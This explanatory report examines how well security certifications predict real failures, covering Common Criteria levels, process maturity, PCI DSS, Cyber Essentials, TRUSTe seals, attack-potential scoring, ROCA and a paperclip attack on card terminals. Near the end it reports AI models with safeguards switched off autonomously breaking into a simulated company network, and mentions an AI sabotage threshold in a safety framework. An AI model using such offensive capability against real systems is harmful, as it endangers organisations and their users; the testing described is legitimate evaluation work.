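To compare assurance levels with vulnerabilities, the researchers used Spearman's rank correlation. It ignores the size of the gaps between values and asks only whether two orderings agree. A value of 1 means that they match exactly, −1 that one is the reverse of the other, and 0 that neither helps to predict the other. This suits EALs, because EAL4 is more than EAL2 but not twice as much. Take five invented firewalls, with the average severity of their known flaws on the usual scale from 0 to 10:

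| Level | Average severity | Severity rank (1 = mildest) | Difference from level rank, squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAL1 | 8.1 | 4 | 9 |
| EAL2 | 6.5 | 2 | 0 |
| EAL3 | 9.0 | 5 | 4 |
| EAL4 | 5.9 | 1 | 9 |
| EAL5 | 7.4 | 3 | 4 |

When there are no ties, the formula is 1 − 6*D*/(*n*(*n*² − 1)), where *n* is the number of products and *D* is the sum of the last column. Here that gives 1 − (6 × 26)/(5 × 24) = −0.3. Higher levels are weakly associated with milder flaws. In six of the ten possible pairs of these firewalls, the one with the higher level has the milder flaws.

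The real correlation between EAL and severity was about this strong. The researchers also tested the separate requirements that make up the levels, and these are some of the results:

| What the evaluators graded | Correlation with number of CVEs | Correlation with average severity |
|---|---|---|
| EAL | −0.02 | −0.28 |
| Vulnerability analysis | −0.08 | −0.34 |
| Control of versions and changes | −0.08 | −0.35 |
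| Test coverage | −0.03 | −0.33 |
| Interface specification | −0.06 | −0.24 |
| Procedures for fixing reported flaws | 0.06 | 0.14 |

A product's EAL was almost useless for predicting how many vulnerabilities would become known while its certificate was valid. The correlation of −0.02 is small enough to be chance. The correlation with severity is very unlikely to be chance. Janovsky and colleagues describe correlations of this size as strong, but "moderate" at most seems more accurate.

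The severity result also comes from fewer products than the sample of 2,927 listed for EAL in the paper's table, because a product with no known vulnerabilities has no average severity. Judging by the published p-value, the −0.28 seems to come from fewer than 200 products.

The separate results don't show which requirements matter most, because a vendor that aims for a higher level usually has to meet higher grades of several requirements at once. The study therefore can't separate the effect of better vulnerability analysis from that of better version control. The researchers tested only for negative links and say they found no positive ones, yet in the last row of the table, products with stricter procedures for fixing reported flaws had slightly more CVEs. One plausible reason is that a vendor with a good system for handling flaws also publishes more of them.

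The main weakness of CVE counts is that they depend on how hard people look and what they report, as well as on how many flaws exist. A popular operating system attracts thousands of researchers, while a specialised device with a higher EAL may attract none. The software found database entries for only 684 certificates, so most products in the calculation counted as having no vulnerabilities because nothing matched. The correlations also don't adjust for product type, which could explain some of the severity result, since a flaw that anyone can reach over the internet scores higher than one that requires access to the machine.

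The researchers also counted flaws in parts of the product that the laboratory never examined. One certified network camera had a network interface that the evaluation treated as always trusted, so the evaluators probably didn't test it. Counting flaws there is unfair to the laboratory, but most customers think the certificate covers the whole product.

The study compares certified products with each other, so it can't show whether certification is better than none. It comes closest when it compares types of flaw, where certified products had much the same mistakes as open-source projects, with buffer overflows the most common. The group's 2024 paper maps which certified products depend on one another and does not retest how EALs relate to vulnerabilities. In 2026, Patel still considered this kind of large-scale analysis the right way to measure how often failures occur.

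### Process maturity and severe defects

*Does Software Process Improvement Reduce the Severity of Defects?* (Harter, Kemerer and Slaughter, 2011) used an unusually good opportunity to test the Capability Maturity Model (CMM), the five-level scale for software developers. The study followed one large firm for twenty years while it built an inventory system of 7.7 million lines of code for a single customer and rose from level 1 to level 5.

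The firm and its customer recorded 7,545 defects, 6,190 of them before the customer accepted the software and 1,355 in use. They followed a written procedure to agree on the severity of each defect, and assessors from outside the development group set the CMM levels. The researchers counted a defect as severe if it crashed the system or stopped an important function from working. They estimated how the chance of a defect being severe varied with the CMM level, after allowing for each project's size, complexity and clarity of requirements.

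For a project near the average, a defect found during development was about 3 percentage points less likely to be severe with one more maturity level, and a defect found in use was about 14 points less likely. In complex projects, the estimated share of development defects that were severe fell from 66% at level 1 to 45% at level 5, but in simple projects it fell only from 61% to 60%. Higher maturity also made little difference to the severity of development defects when the customer's requirements were vague, presumably because a disciplined process can't help much if the developers don't know what to build.

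The share of severe defects could fall just because minor defects became more common. That probably didn't happen here, since Harter and colleagues cite earlier research in which total defects also fell as maturity rose. But they also describe an improvement programme at Hewlett-Packard in which severe errors seem to have become a larger share of the remaining defects. After nine years, the company had cut its defect density to a sixth of its original level, but its critical and serious errors only to two-fifths.

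Studying one firm kept many things constant, such as the programming language and the customer, but it also tied maturity closely to time. Over twenty years the firm may have bought better tools and come to understand the system better, which could explain some of the improvement. The maturity level dropped from 3 to 2 in the thirteenth year before recovering, which helps a little in separating maturity from time, because a steady trend would not have reversed. The 7,545 defects also provide less independent evidence than their number suggests, since they came from a few dozen projects and all the defects in a project share its rating.

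Even with these problems, this is better evidence than most security schemes have, because the researchers compared the same organisation at different levels and measured results separately from process. But they measured defects of every kind, and a crash in an inventory system differs from a flaw that an attacker can exploit. A mature process may do less about flaws that nobody was looking for.

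### No compliant companies among nearly 300 victims

Verizon investigated nearly 300 payment card breaches between 2010 and 2016 and reports that none of the organisations fully complied with PCI DSS at the time of its breach. How strongly this supports the standard depends on how many of the companies that escaped a breach were fully compliant.

Suppose that 10,000 companies accept cards and 300 of them are breached, with compliance making no difference to the risk. If 5,000 of the companies are fully compliant, about 150 of the breached companies should be compliant, and finding none would be strong evidence that compliance protects against breaches. If only 100 are compliant, about three of them should be breached, and there is about a one in twenty chance that none would be. If only 20 are compliant, it is more likely than not that none would be breached.

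Verizon's assessments give a rough idea of how common full compliance is. The share of companies that were fully compliant at their interim assessment rose from 11.1% in 2012 to 55.4% in 2016. If compliance had no effect on breaches, even the lower figure would imply about 33 compliant companies among 300 victims, so the rarity of full compliance can't by itself explain a much smaller number. But the two groups differ in other ways. Most of the assessed companies had passed before and were working to pass again, while the victims may have included many that had never had a full assessment.

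Figures for a single requirement are more useful. Verizon found that 80.1% of breached organisations did not meet Requirement 3, which covers the protection of stored card data. Among the companies it assessed in 2016, 23% did not fully meet it. The groups are no better matched than before, but Verizon gives a figure for each, and the requirement clearly relates to the theft of card data.

Another problem with the victims' figure is that investigators judged compliance after the breach. Imagine 1,000 companies that each fail one of several hundred requirements. Assessors check only samples, so they find the gap in 450 companies and pass the other 550. Attackers then break into 30 companies at random. Investigators spend weeks tracing each break-in and find the gap every time. Measured compliance is 55% among the assessed companies and zero among the victims, very close to Verizon's figures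 for 2016, even though the gaps did not affect which companies were attacked.

If investigators also count a control as present only when it works, the claim that compliant companies don't suffer breaches becomes circular. Any successful attack then proves that some control was missing, so no breached company can count as compliant, whatever the standard requires. A fairer test would use the verdict from before the breach. Target passed its assessment weeks before the intruders arrived, so it would count as a compliant company that suffered a breach, whatever investigators found later.

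### Cyber Essentials and 92% fewer claims

Cyber Essentials is a British government scheme for basic security. Anne W explains in *A decade of Cyber Essentials* that officials designed it after studying attacks on several large organisations and concluding that one or more of five controls would have stopped the attackers. The controls are firewalls, secure settings, control of user accounts, protection against malware and prompt updates. For the basic certificate, an organisation completes a questionnaire and a certification body reviews it. The higher level, Cyber Essentials Plus, adds independent technical testing.

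Ministers cite insurance claims as proof that Cyber Essentials works. Clark told supporters in an October 2024 speech, *Cyber Essentials 10 years on*, that certified organisations were 92% less likely to make a claim on their cyber insurance. A government press release of February 2026, *Businesses urged to “lock the door” on cyber criminals*, gave the figure as 92% fewer claims and added "proving it works".

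The figure comes from the provider of the free insurance that many certified organisations receive, according to Anne W, head of industry assurance at the National Cyber Security Centre. The government has no direct record of incidents to compare it with. When a member of parliament asked how many organisations that reported incidents had already adopted the scheme, the minister replied in writing that the department knew which organisations held certificates but not whether they had reported an incident (Narayan, 2025, *Cybercrime*).

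A claim rate is a reasonable outcome measure, but the comparison depends on who the uncertified policyholders were. Pye Tait Consulting's government-commissioned *Cyber Essentials Scheme Impact Evaluation* (2024) gives an earlier version of the figure with a clearer comparison group. It reports that certified organisations made 80% fewer claims in 2022 than uncertified organisations with the same insurance policy. Even with the same policy, the certified firms may have been smaller, in safer industries or better run.

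The free policy could also affect who claims. A firm that received cover with its certificate may forget about it or may never have taken it up, so it could suffer the same attack as a firm that paid for insurance but make no claim. The press release's wording is also a problem, because the 92% is meaningful only as a rate. The Record's *Trickle-down cyber economics* reports that fewer than 1% of eligible organisations held a certificate in early 2024, and a group that small would make far fewer claims in total even if the scheme did nothing.

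Firms that seek certification probably differ from those that don't. The certified and formerly certified firms that Pye Tait Consulting surveyed thought it highly likely that they would have put the controls in place anyway. Pye Tait warns that such firms may be more inclined towards security to begin with, and may also be overconfident. Some firms may also certify because they have just been attacked, which could make the scheme look worse than it is in a simple comparison. For the government's *Cyber security longitudinal survey* (2026), Ipsos followed the same medium and large organisations over several years and found that those that had suffered a harmful incident were more likely to improve their adherence to all five Cyber Essentials controls afterwards.

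There is better evidence for the controls than for the certificate. Pye Tait Consulting cites a 2015 technical evaluation in which the controls mitigated 99% of the internet-based vulnerabilities examined, while none were mitigated without them. This shows that the controls can work when they are in place, but not how often certified firms keep them in place. The basic certificate relies on the firms' own answers.

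Pye Tait Consulting's survey mostly measured opinion. Of 606 current and former certificate holders, 82% were confident that the controls protected them against common threats. But 516 organisations that had never held a certificate were similarly confident about their security, so confidence is weak evidence of protection. Clark also told the anniversary audience that organisations which require certificates from their suppliers have fewer incidents through those suppliers. In the evaluation published the same day, only 8% of certificate holders had noticed such a reduction, and 57% found it too hard to judge.

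A gap of 92% is large, and selection would have to be strong to produce all of it. Certified firms probably do suffer fewer common attacks, but nobody can say how much of the difference is due to the certificate. In the survey, 35% of holders said they first got certified mainly because government contracts required it. These firms had less choice, so an insurer could help to isolate the certificate's effect by comparing them with similar firms whose contracts had no such requirement, or by comparing each firm's claims before and after it was certified.

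### A seal that attracted worse websites

Cyber Essentials may look good partly because careful firms choose it. A certificate can also attract the firms that buyers most need to avoid, which economists call adverse selection. As in Akerlof's used-car market, the worst parties to deal with are the keenest to take part, and the other side can't tell which they are. A dishonest website has a lot to gain from a badge that marks it as trustworthy, and it will apply if the badge is easy to get.

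Edelman (2009), in *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*, tested this on TRUSTe, a company that sold privacy seals to websites. For an independent measure of the sites' behaviour he used SiteAdvisor, a company whose software visited websites automatically. It gave each sign-up form a fresh email address and counted the messages that arrived, and it installed the programs a site offered and scanned them for spyware. Among roughly half a million popular sites, the results were:

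| | Trustworthy | Untrustworthy | Share untrustworthy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certified by TRUSTe | 874 | 50 | 5.4% |
| Not certified by TRUSTe | 515,309 | 13,148 | 2.5% |

A site with the seal was therefore more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as a site without it. "Untrustworthy" covered practices from sending too much email to distributing spyware, so not all of these sites were strictly malicious.

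A seal is evidence that a site is trustworthy only if trustworthy sites are more likely to hold it than untrustworthy ones. In Edelman's data, 0.17% of trustworthy sites held the seal, compared with 0.38% of untrustworthy ones. A visitor who understood this would have trusted a site slightly less on seeing the seal, though the seal didn't necessarily make any site behave worse.

TRUSTe's customers may have done worse because they ran more complicated websites, which have more ways to fail an automated test. Edelman repeated the analysis using only sites with sign-up forms or downloads, and the negative link weakened but remained. He also controlled for each site's popularity.

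TRUSTe (2006) rejected the conclusion, saying that 12% of applicants failed to earn certification and that every successful applicant had to change something first. This supports the claim that certification took effort, but it doesn't show that the right 12% failed. A better objection is that the seal covered privacy practices, while SiteAdvisor looked for spam and unwanted software. A site could send its users hundreds of emails a week without breaking TRUSTe's rules. Edelman, who discloses that he sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board, replies in *Certifications and Site Trustworthiness* that most users would side with SiteAdvisor if the two disagreed. He is probably right about users, because they saw a badge about trust and were unlikely to read the rules behind it.

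TRUSTe relied largely on what applicants said about themselves. A rival seal, BBBOnLine, also required membership of a local Better Business Bureau, which made its own checks. Only 3 of its 287 sites in the sample (about 1%) were untrustworthy. This fits the idea that stricter entry keeps bad applicants out, but the ordinary rate would have produced only about seven, so the difference could be chance. Among sites with forms or downloads, Edelman's estimate for BBBOnLine turns negative, though that could also be chance. The scheme was slow and small, and it later closed to new applicants.

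Edelman suggests that sites can keep paying for a seal like TRUSTe's because users are slow to stop believing it. TRUSTe's first members were reputable and gave the seal a good name, which less reputable sites could then profit from. In old membership lists, he found that none of the 28 members from January 1998 were untrustworthy, compared with 3.4% of the 1,554 in January 2006. He had to judge the earlier members by their later behaviour, so the trend is only approximate.

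### Which schemes have evidence behind them

The best evidence favours schemes in which outsiders examine the work in some depth, and it is more about how severe flaws are than how many there are. Higher Common Criteria levels are associated with somewhat milder known flaws, and at one firm a more mature process was associated with fewer severe defects. A buyer choosing between two firewalls with similar Security Targets could reasonably give a small preference to the one with the higher EAL, but should not expect it to need fewer patches.

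There is good reason to think that basic controls such as those in Cyber Essentials and PCI DSS work, but much weaker evidence that certification predicts fewer or milder failures. A seal based mainly on the applicant's own word deserves no credit without outcome data, and TRUSTe's case suggests it may even be a bad sign. None of these studies tested SOC 2, ISO 27001 or CMMC, so customers who trust those certifications are relying on the argument that good controls should help.

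Insurers are probably in the best position to improve on this, because they can see which customers hold which certificates and which of them later claim. At least one provider has already matched certificates with claims to produce the Cyber Essentials figure. Publishing the number of firms in each group, their sizes and industries, and the dates of their certificates and claims would let outsiders check how much of the 92% remains in a fair comparison.

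## Measuring the effort needed to break a system

Counting breaches takes years and depends on victims reporting them. A quicker outcome measure would be the effort an attacker needs to get in. If a student can break into one firewall in an afternoon and another resists specialists for months, a buyer can choose between them without claims data. People have tried to express that effort in points, hours and dollars.

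### Scoring an attack in points

The Common Criteria already include a points score, called attack potential. Evaluators add up the points for five factors, using this table from Common Criteria's *Common Methodology for Information Technology Security Evaluation* (2022):

| Factor | Points |
|---|---|
| Time to find the weakness and carry out the attack | Up to a day 0, a week 1, a fortnight 2, a month 4; then 3 more for each extra month up to four months (13), 2 more for each of the next two (17), and 19 for anything longer |
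| Expertise | Layman 0, proficient 3, expert 6, experts in several fields 8 |
| Knowledge of the product | Public 0, restricted 3, sensitive 7, critical 11 |
| Window of opportunity | Unlimited access 0, easy 1, moderate 4, difficult 10 |
| Equipment | Standard 0, specialised 4, bespoke 7, several kinds of bespoke 9 |

Knowledge is "restricted" if the developer shares it under a non-disclosure agreement, and "critical" if only a few individuals have it. The window of opportunity covers how long the attacker needs access and how many copies of the product the attack uses up. It is "easy" if the attack requires less than a day of access and fewer than ten copies.

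Suppose an expert buys a second-hand firewall and spends three weeks working out how to recover its stored passwords by measuring how much power it draws. She then needs an hour alone with the customer's firewall. The time earns 4 points, her expertise 6 and the hour of access 1. Power-analysis tools count as specialised equipment, which adds 4, and she used only public information. The total is 15. The evaluator then looks up what a successful attack with that score means for the certificate:

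| Points | Attack potential needed | Vulnerability-analysis levels the product fails |
|---|---|---|
| 0–9 | Basic | 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 |
| 10–13 | Enhanced-basic | 3, 4 and 5 |
| 14–19 | Moderate | 4 and 5 |
| 20–24 | High | 5 |
| 25 or more | Beyond high | None |

The firewall fails at level 4 but passes at level 3, the level that EAL4 calls for. A laboratory can therefore know that an attack works and still pass the product. It records the weakness as a "residual vulnerability", one that only a stronger attacker than the certificate assumes could exploit. *Scheme Note 22* (2022), from the Swedish certification body CSEC, requires reporting only for residual vulnerabilities in the next category up. At level 2 that category is enhanced-basic, so this attack might not appear in the laboratory's report.

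The methodology also includes a worked example in which users log in with a code of four to six digits. No digit may repeat, and runs such as 7-6-5-4 are banned, so there are 5,026 valid four-digit codes (10 × 9 × 8 × 7 = 5,040, minus 14 runs). The terminal locks for an hour after six wrong guesses, but the count resets every five minutes, so an attacker can make five guesses every five minutes indefinitely. The methodology gives one point to this attack, which takes about 2,513 minutes, or 42 hours, on average against a four-digit code.

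The scores look more exact than they are. Common Criteria states that the values are "not mathematically proven" and that evaluators may need to adjust them for particular technologies. Evaluators often estimate the effort without carrying out the whole attack. The scale also gives every attack that takes more than six months the same 19 points for time, whether it takes seven months or seven years. Needing an expert adds 6 points, for a total of 25, so even the top level doesn't promise resistance to one expert who works for seven months with public information and an ordinary computer.

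The biggest difficulty is that the score describes an attack, and attacks get easier. If the expert publishes her method with software that runs on a cheap laptop, the next attacker may need no skill, no special equipment and less than a day. The score would then fall from 15 to 1, and the firewall would fail at every level even though it hasn't changed.

### How EUCC uses the score

The European Union's certification scheme, EUCC, is built around these levels. Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/482* (2024), a certificate is graded "substantial" for vulnerability-analysis levels 1 and 2 or "high" for levels 3 to 5, and vendors can't assess themselves. Levels 4 and 5 are mostly reserved for smartcards and for hardware in protective casings, such as payment terminals, because evaluators have agreed on methods for attacking them.

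Two products can both be graded "high" even though one, at level 3, has to resist attacks that need up to 13 points and the other, at level 5, has to resist attacks that need up to 24. The official label shows the level as well as the grade, so a buyer can tell them apart.

EUCC also deals with attacks that become easier. When a vendor learns of a possible weakness in a certified product, it must analyse the impact and, where applicable, recalculate the attack potential. If the attackers assumed in the certificate could now exploit the weakness, the vendor must propose a remedy. If there is no remedy, the certification body withdraws the certificate. Certificates normally last at most five years. An unchanged product may also need reassessment because the threats to it have changed. Under an amendment, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/2462* (2025), the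 certification body should withdraw the certificate of a product that fails, though it may issue a new one with a different scope.

These rules are sensible, and better than leaving a certificate in force for ten years, as happened with Windows 2000, but they still depend on someone finding the weakness and telling the vendor.

### A $25,000 requirement and a paperclip

Some schemes state the required effort in money. Visa set such a requirement for PIN-entry devices, the terminals in which shoppers insert a card and type their PIN. A device qualified if defeating its tamper detection would cost an attacker more than $25,000, or if inserting a bug that steals PINs would cost more than $25,000, take more than ten hours, or be detected.

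In *Thinking Inside the Box* (2008), Drimer, Murdoch and Anderson examined two approved card terminals common in British shops, the Ingenico i3300 and the Dione Xtreme, which they bought online for less than $20 each. The Ingenico had a switch to detect someone opening the case and a circuit layer to detect drilling. It also had a rear compartment for optional extra cards, where a bent paperclip could pass through a hole in the circuit board and reach the line between the customer's card and the processor. That line carried the PIN and card details unencrypted. On the Dione, the researchers drilled a 0.8 mm hole and inserted a needle. Either attack took minutes with practice. They repeated the Ingenico attack for a BBC programme on a terminal from a London shop, without setting off the alarm.

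Drimer and colleagues found that most of the protective parts worked as intended. The devices guarded the bank's cryptographic keys fairly well, so a tester might have found those keys expensive to steal. But the customer's PIN took a route outside that protection. Evaluators therefore need to specify the attacker's target when they give a cost figure, and to give a separate figure for each thing worth stealing.

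The Ingenico device defeated with a paperclip was not certified under the Common Criteria, although Patel describes it as certified. Murdoch and colleagues found that a licensed laboratory had evaluated it under the British banks' own scheme, without the government body that issues certificates. The failure therefore doesn't show what a full certification would have missed, but it does show that a precise requirement that an attack cost $25,000 is no use if nobody looks for cheaper attacks. Criminals were carrying out similar attacks on the Ingenico before the researchers published.

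Lock testers had the same trouble when they used time as the measure. Two American standards, UL 437 and BHMA 156.30, ignored bumping, vibration and other ways of bypassing the mechanism. Anderson and Fuloria argue that vendors in effect wrote these standards and chose threats they could handle fairly easily. A burglar can choose any method, so the time that matters is that of the quickest one.

### ROCA and the price of a key

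The chips affected by ROCA had been through much harder testing than the PIN-entry devices. Infineon made them for identity cards, security tokens and computers. SC Magazine's *ROCA vulnerability threatens RSA encrypted devices on heels of KRACK scare* (2017) gives their certification as EAL5+. Evaluators had judged such chips resistant to attackers with high attack potential, which on the general table means that every attack scoring fewer than 25 points should have failed.

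The chips generated keys for RSA, a method of encryption and digital signature. An RSA public key contains the product of two large secret primes, and anyone who finds the primes can use the private key. Infineon's software generated primes with a particular structure, so an attacker had far fewer candidates to try. *The Return of Coppersmith's Attack* (2017), the paper that described the flaw, dates the software to 2012 at the latest and estimates that it affected at least tens of millions of devices. The attack requires only the public key, not physical access to the card. Checking whether a key is vulnerable takes microseconds on a laptop.

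CERT-EU's *Security Advisory 2017-023* (2017) gives the worst-case time and cost of breaking a key on 1,000 rented Amazon machines. A 1,024-bit key would take 45 minutes and cost $76, and a 2,048-bit key would take 17 days and cost $40,300. The averages are half those figures.

The points table shows how such a chip could pass. If several experts needed more than six months to discover the attack, it would have scored at least 27 and been out of scope even at level 5. Once they had published the method, a proficient attacker could follow it. Seventeen days scores 4 points, proficiency scores 3, and the rented machines score 4 because hundreds of linked computers count as specialised equipment. The total is 11, which is rated enhanced-basic. Smartcard evaluators use their own version of the table, so these scores are approximate, but the drop would be large on any version.

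The evaluators may also have thought the problem was outside their task. Common Criteria exclude weaknesses in cryptographic algorithms from vulnerability analysis and leave the correctness of the implementation to other parts of the evaluation. Infineon's method of choosing primes fell somewhere between an algorithm and its implementation. *Factoring RSA Keys from Certified Smart Cards* (2013) had reported that researchers broke 184 keys because certified government cards generated them with poor randomness. ROCA was a different mistake, but the earlier case was a good reason to examine the keys that certified cards produce. Janovsky and colleagues name two later flaws, Minerva and TPM-Fail, that also exposed private keys in products with high assurance levels.

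Even after the attack was public, estimates of its cost differed widely. Estonia used the chips in identity cards that citizens could use to vote online. anarc.at's *ROCA* (2017) reports that the government called election fraud "complicated and not cheap", apparently relying on an expert's figure of about €60 billion. That is roughly the cost of breaking 750,000 keys at $80,000 each, the price Estonia cited. But SecurityWeek explains that the $80,000 came from an early version of the attack, that the researchers had since cut the cost to $20,000, and that forging even 10% of the cards could change a result. Forging that many would cost about $1.5 billion, a fortieth of the first estimate, and impersonating one particular person would cost only $20,000.

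The cryptographers Bernstein and Lange (blog.cr.yp.to, 2017) reconstructed the attack from the little the researchers had announced. They finished before the full paper appeared, and their version was 5–25% faster. They also noted that a 2016 paper had contained enough for a capable attacker to work out the rest. The effort needed to break a card may therefore have been low for a year or more before anyone published an estimate of it.

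### Letting a market set the price

An evaluator's estimate covers only the attacks that the evaluator thinks of. In 2002 Stuart Schechter, then a doctoral student at Harvard, proposed measuring a system's "cost to break" by offering rewards to other people for finding flaws. He defined this as the lowest expected cost for anyone to find and exploit a weakness in the system. A vendor might offer $1,000 for a way into its firewall and raise the offer each week until somebody claims it. If somebody claims it at $14,000, finding that flaw probably cost no more than that. If nobody has claimed a $50,000 offer after a year, the product looks stronger, provided that enough skilled people knew about the offer and wanted the money.

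Many companies run bug bounties, which are standing offers to pay for reported flaws. Most are a poor measure of the effort needed to break a system because the vendor sets the price in advance and pays that same price for many flaws. Apple said in October 2025 that it would pay up to $2 million for the most serious attacks on its products. An iPhone owner can infer that Apple thinks such attacks are rare and valuable, but can't tell from the offer how much the next one will cost to find.

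Brokers who buy unpublished attacks and resell them, mostly to governments, also advertise prices. In 2019 Zerodium offered up to $2 million for a way to take over an iPhone without any action by its owner, and later that year up to $2.5 million for the Android equivalent. In May 2020 it announced that it would stop buying several types of iPhone attack for two or three months because it had received so many. That was useful evidence about iPhone security, but prices also depend on how many governments want to spy on a given phone's users. An obscure firewall might have no advertised price either because nobody can break it or because there is no demand for attacks on it.

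Steven Bellovin, a security researcher at Columbia University, objected in a 2006 essay that software is too brittle for its strength to be measured. A steel door weakens gradually as someone cuts it, and engineers can test a sample of the steel. In software, one mistake in a critical place can remove all protection. Adding a second layer of defence doesn't make the strength much easier to calculate, since each layer may contain such a mistake and nobody knows how easy either one is to find. An expert may need a year to find one, or a student may stumble on it tomorrow, and afterwards everyone else can copy the attack with almost no effort.

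Herley's argument about unfalsifiable claims also applies to rewards. An unclaimed reward, like his fifteen years with a weak password, is a case where nothing happened. It can't prove that breaking the firewall costs more than $50,000, because someone may have found a cheaper attack and kept it, or sold it to a criminal who paid more.

Both objections rule out a permanent price, but they matter less for comparisons over a fixed period. If two similar firewalls carry the same well-publicised reward, and one vendor pays out in the first week while the other hasn't paid after a year, a buyer learns something that isn't in either vendor's design documents. The vendor can also make a testable claim, such as that nobody will collect the $50,000 in the next 90 days.

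### What 60 failed attacks show

A successful attack, unlike a failed one, puts an upper limit on the cost of breaking a system, since the cheapest attack can't cost more than one that somebody has carried out. It gives no lower limit, because a cheaper method might exist. The paperclip attack showed that stealing a PIN cost a few dollars at most.

When testers fail to break a system, their failures are evidence about how similar attackers would do. Suppose 60 testers attack a firewall independently, each with the same chance *p* of getting in, and all of them fail. The probability of that result is (1 − *p*)^60, which equals 5% when *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/60), or about 4.9%. If *p* were higher, 60 straight failures would happen less than 5% of the time. The rule of three approximates this limit. After *n* failures and no successes, the success rate is below about 3/*n* with 95% confidence, which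 here gives 3/60, or 5%.

That result is weaker than it may sound. If the real success rate is 1%, 60 failures in a row are slightly more likely than not, but there is about a 95% chance that at least one of 300 similar attackers would succeed. Lowering the limit to 1% takes about 300 failures, and lowering it to 0.1% takes about 3,000, but few vendors will pay for that many penetration tests.

The testers also have to be independent of each other and typical of the attackers the buyer fears. Sixty people from one company who follow the same checklist are closer to one tester than to 60, because none of them will try a method the checklist omits. Sixty lock-pickers could all fail to open a lock that the first burglar with a bump key would open.

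### Why cryptographers can do better

Cryptographers have something closer to a unit of effort. They can state how hard it is to factor a number, or split it into primes, in terms of its length in bits. The number is public, anyone can check a solution, and researchers publish their methods and running times. A set of challenge numbers has given people a reason to try since 1991.

The work needed to factor a large number *N* with the number field sieve, the best known method, grows predictably, at roughly exp(1.92 × (ln *N*)^(1/3) × (ln ln *N*)^(2/3)). Ignoring the formula's smaller terms, an 896-bit number takes about seven times as much work as an 829-bit one, and a 1,024-bit number takes about 30 times as much as the 896-bit one. Someone choosing a key can therefore use the public record to estimate its margin of security. Nobody can do the same for a firewall, because no formula gives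 how much harder version 6 is to break than version 5.

Even this record can fall behind what attackers could do. It stood at 829 bits from 2020 until September 2026, when it was broken twice in 16 days, as PostQuantum.com (September 2026) reported in *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260*. Eric Lu of the AI company Cognition reached 862 bits with the company's Devin agent, and Stephen Weis of Anthropic reached 896 with Claude. The agents adapted existing open-source software to run on graphics processors and used idle machines. Weis said that many organisations with large numbers of such processors could now break 1,024-bit keys. Much of the jump seems to have come from better use of existing methods and hardware, so a determined attacker could probably have beaten the old record for some years.

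A factoring record also applies only to properly generated keys. The flawed 2,048-bit keys on Infineon's chips were more than twice as long as today's record, yet an attacker could break one for the price of a car. Most attackers look for mistakes outside the mathematics, which is all this unit measures.

### A break-in for $168

Until recently, measuring the cost of breaking into a whole network meant paying people to try. AI models can now make many attempts at the same target. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, runs these attempts on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks built for practice attacks. The institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* (December 2026) reports that the two OpenAI models compromised a simulated company network, unaided, in every completed run, whereas the earlier GPT-5.6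 Sol had never succeeded. GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost was $168.

The institute had hardened the network and hadn't deliberately planted a way in, and both models did original security research. But the attack was easier because the institute had switched off the models' safeguards, no defenders were watching, and a setup error gave the models more initial access than intended. An ordinary criminal would first have to get past the safeguards or find a comparable model without them. Breaking into a real company could therefore cost more than $168. The result is still unusually good attack evidence, because the institute reported the attacker, the target, the success rate and the cost together.

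The result also shows how evidence from failed attacks can go out of date. All of GPT-5.6 Sol's attacks on the network failed. If there had been 60 of them, the rule of three would have correctly put that model's success rate below 5%, but the figure would have been useless for predicting what GPT-6 Astra would do. The change was also quick, as no model had beaten the institute's small, weakly defended test network until April 2026.

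Cheap attacks make measurement practical. Sixty human penetration tests at $20,000 each would cost $1.2 million, while 60 model runs at $168 each would cost about $10,000. A firewall buyer, or more likely a testing laboratory, could run the same model 60 times against each of two products in the same network. If the model broke into the first in 12 runs and never into the second, that would be strong evidence that the second was harder for that model to break. Every run would miss attacks that the model can't find, so a laboratory should use several models and some human testers as well.

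The same progress makes each result go out of date sooner. The Common Criteria table gives up to 27 points for the time and expertise an attack requires, on the assumption that both are scarce. A model that supplies both for a few hundred dollars could turn a moderate attack into a basic one for many products at once. An attacker's success rate can go from zero to 100% between one model and the next, so five years is a long time for a certificate to remain valid. A ranking of two firewalls may stay correct after the figures behind it are out of date, but a new model might reverse it by finding a flaw in the higher-ranked one.

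A buyer can use a test result from a given date to choose a firewall that month, but the result is a poor guide to how secure the firewall will be three years into a five-year contract. That depends mostly on whether the vendor keeps attacking its own product with the newest AI models and how quickly it ships fixes, so the buyer also has to ask about the vendor's process.

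## Reading an AI developer's safety framework

A firewall buyer has to ask how the vendor keeps testing and fixing its product. The largest AI developers answer a similar question in their published safety frameworks. Each developer writes its own standard and mostly decides for itself whether it has met that standard.

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, introduced the idea of AI safety frameworks in 2023, and Anthropic published the first one that September. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a survey of what the frameworks share, lists twelve developers that have one.

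### Thresholds, safeguards and who decides

A framework is mostly built around thresholds, which are capabilities that would make a model much more dangerous, such as being able to guide someone with an undergraduate science degree through making a biological weapon. The developer tests its models for these capabilities and applies safeguards if a model has one, such as filters that block dangerous requests and protection against theft of the model's weights, the learned numbers needed to run it. The framework also specifies who makes these decisions and how the company can change the rules.

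OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself. A model is "High" in an area if it could make existing ways of causing severe harm more effective, and "Critical" if it could create new ones. OpenAI must have safeguards before it releases a High model and while it is developing a Critical one. According to OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), staff write one report on a model's capabilities and another on its safeguards. An internal advisory group reviews both and makes recommendations, which the company's leadership can reject.

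Google published version 3.1 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* in April 2026. The framework's thresholds are called Critical Capability Levels. The update raised a security standard and added a section on governance. The analysis *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* considers the update an improvement overall, but finds the governance section thin and the framework still dependent on Google's own judgement. Google DeepMind promises to involve outside parties "where required or appropriate", which leaves Google to decide when that is.

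Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), now at version 3.4, has four thresholds. Two cover chemical and biological weapons, a lower one for known kinds and a higher one for novel kinds. The third covers AI systems that people rely on so heavily, and that have so much access, that they could plausibly carry out sabotage leading to a later catastrophe.

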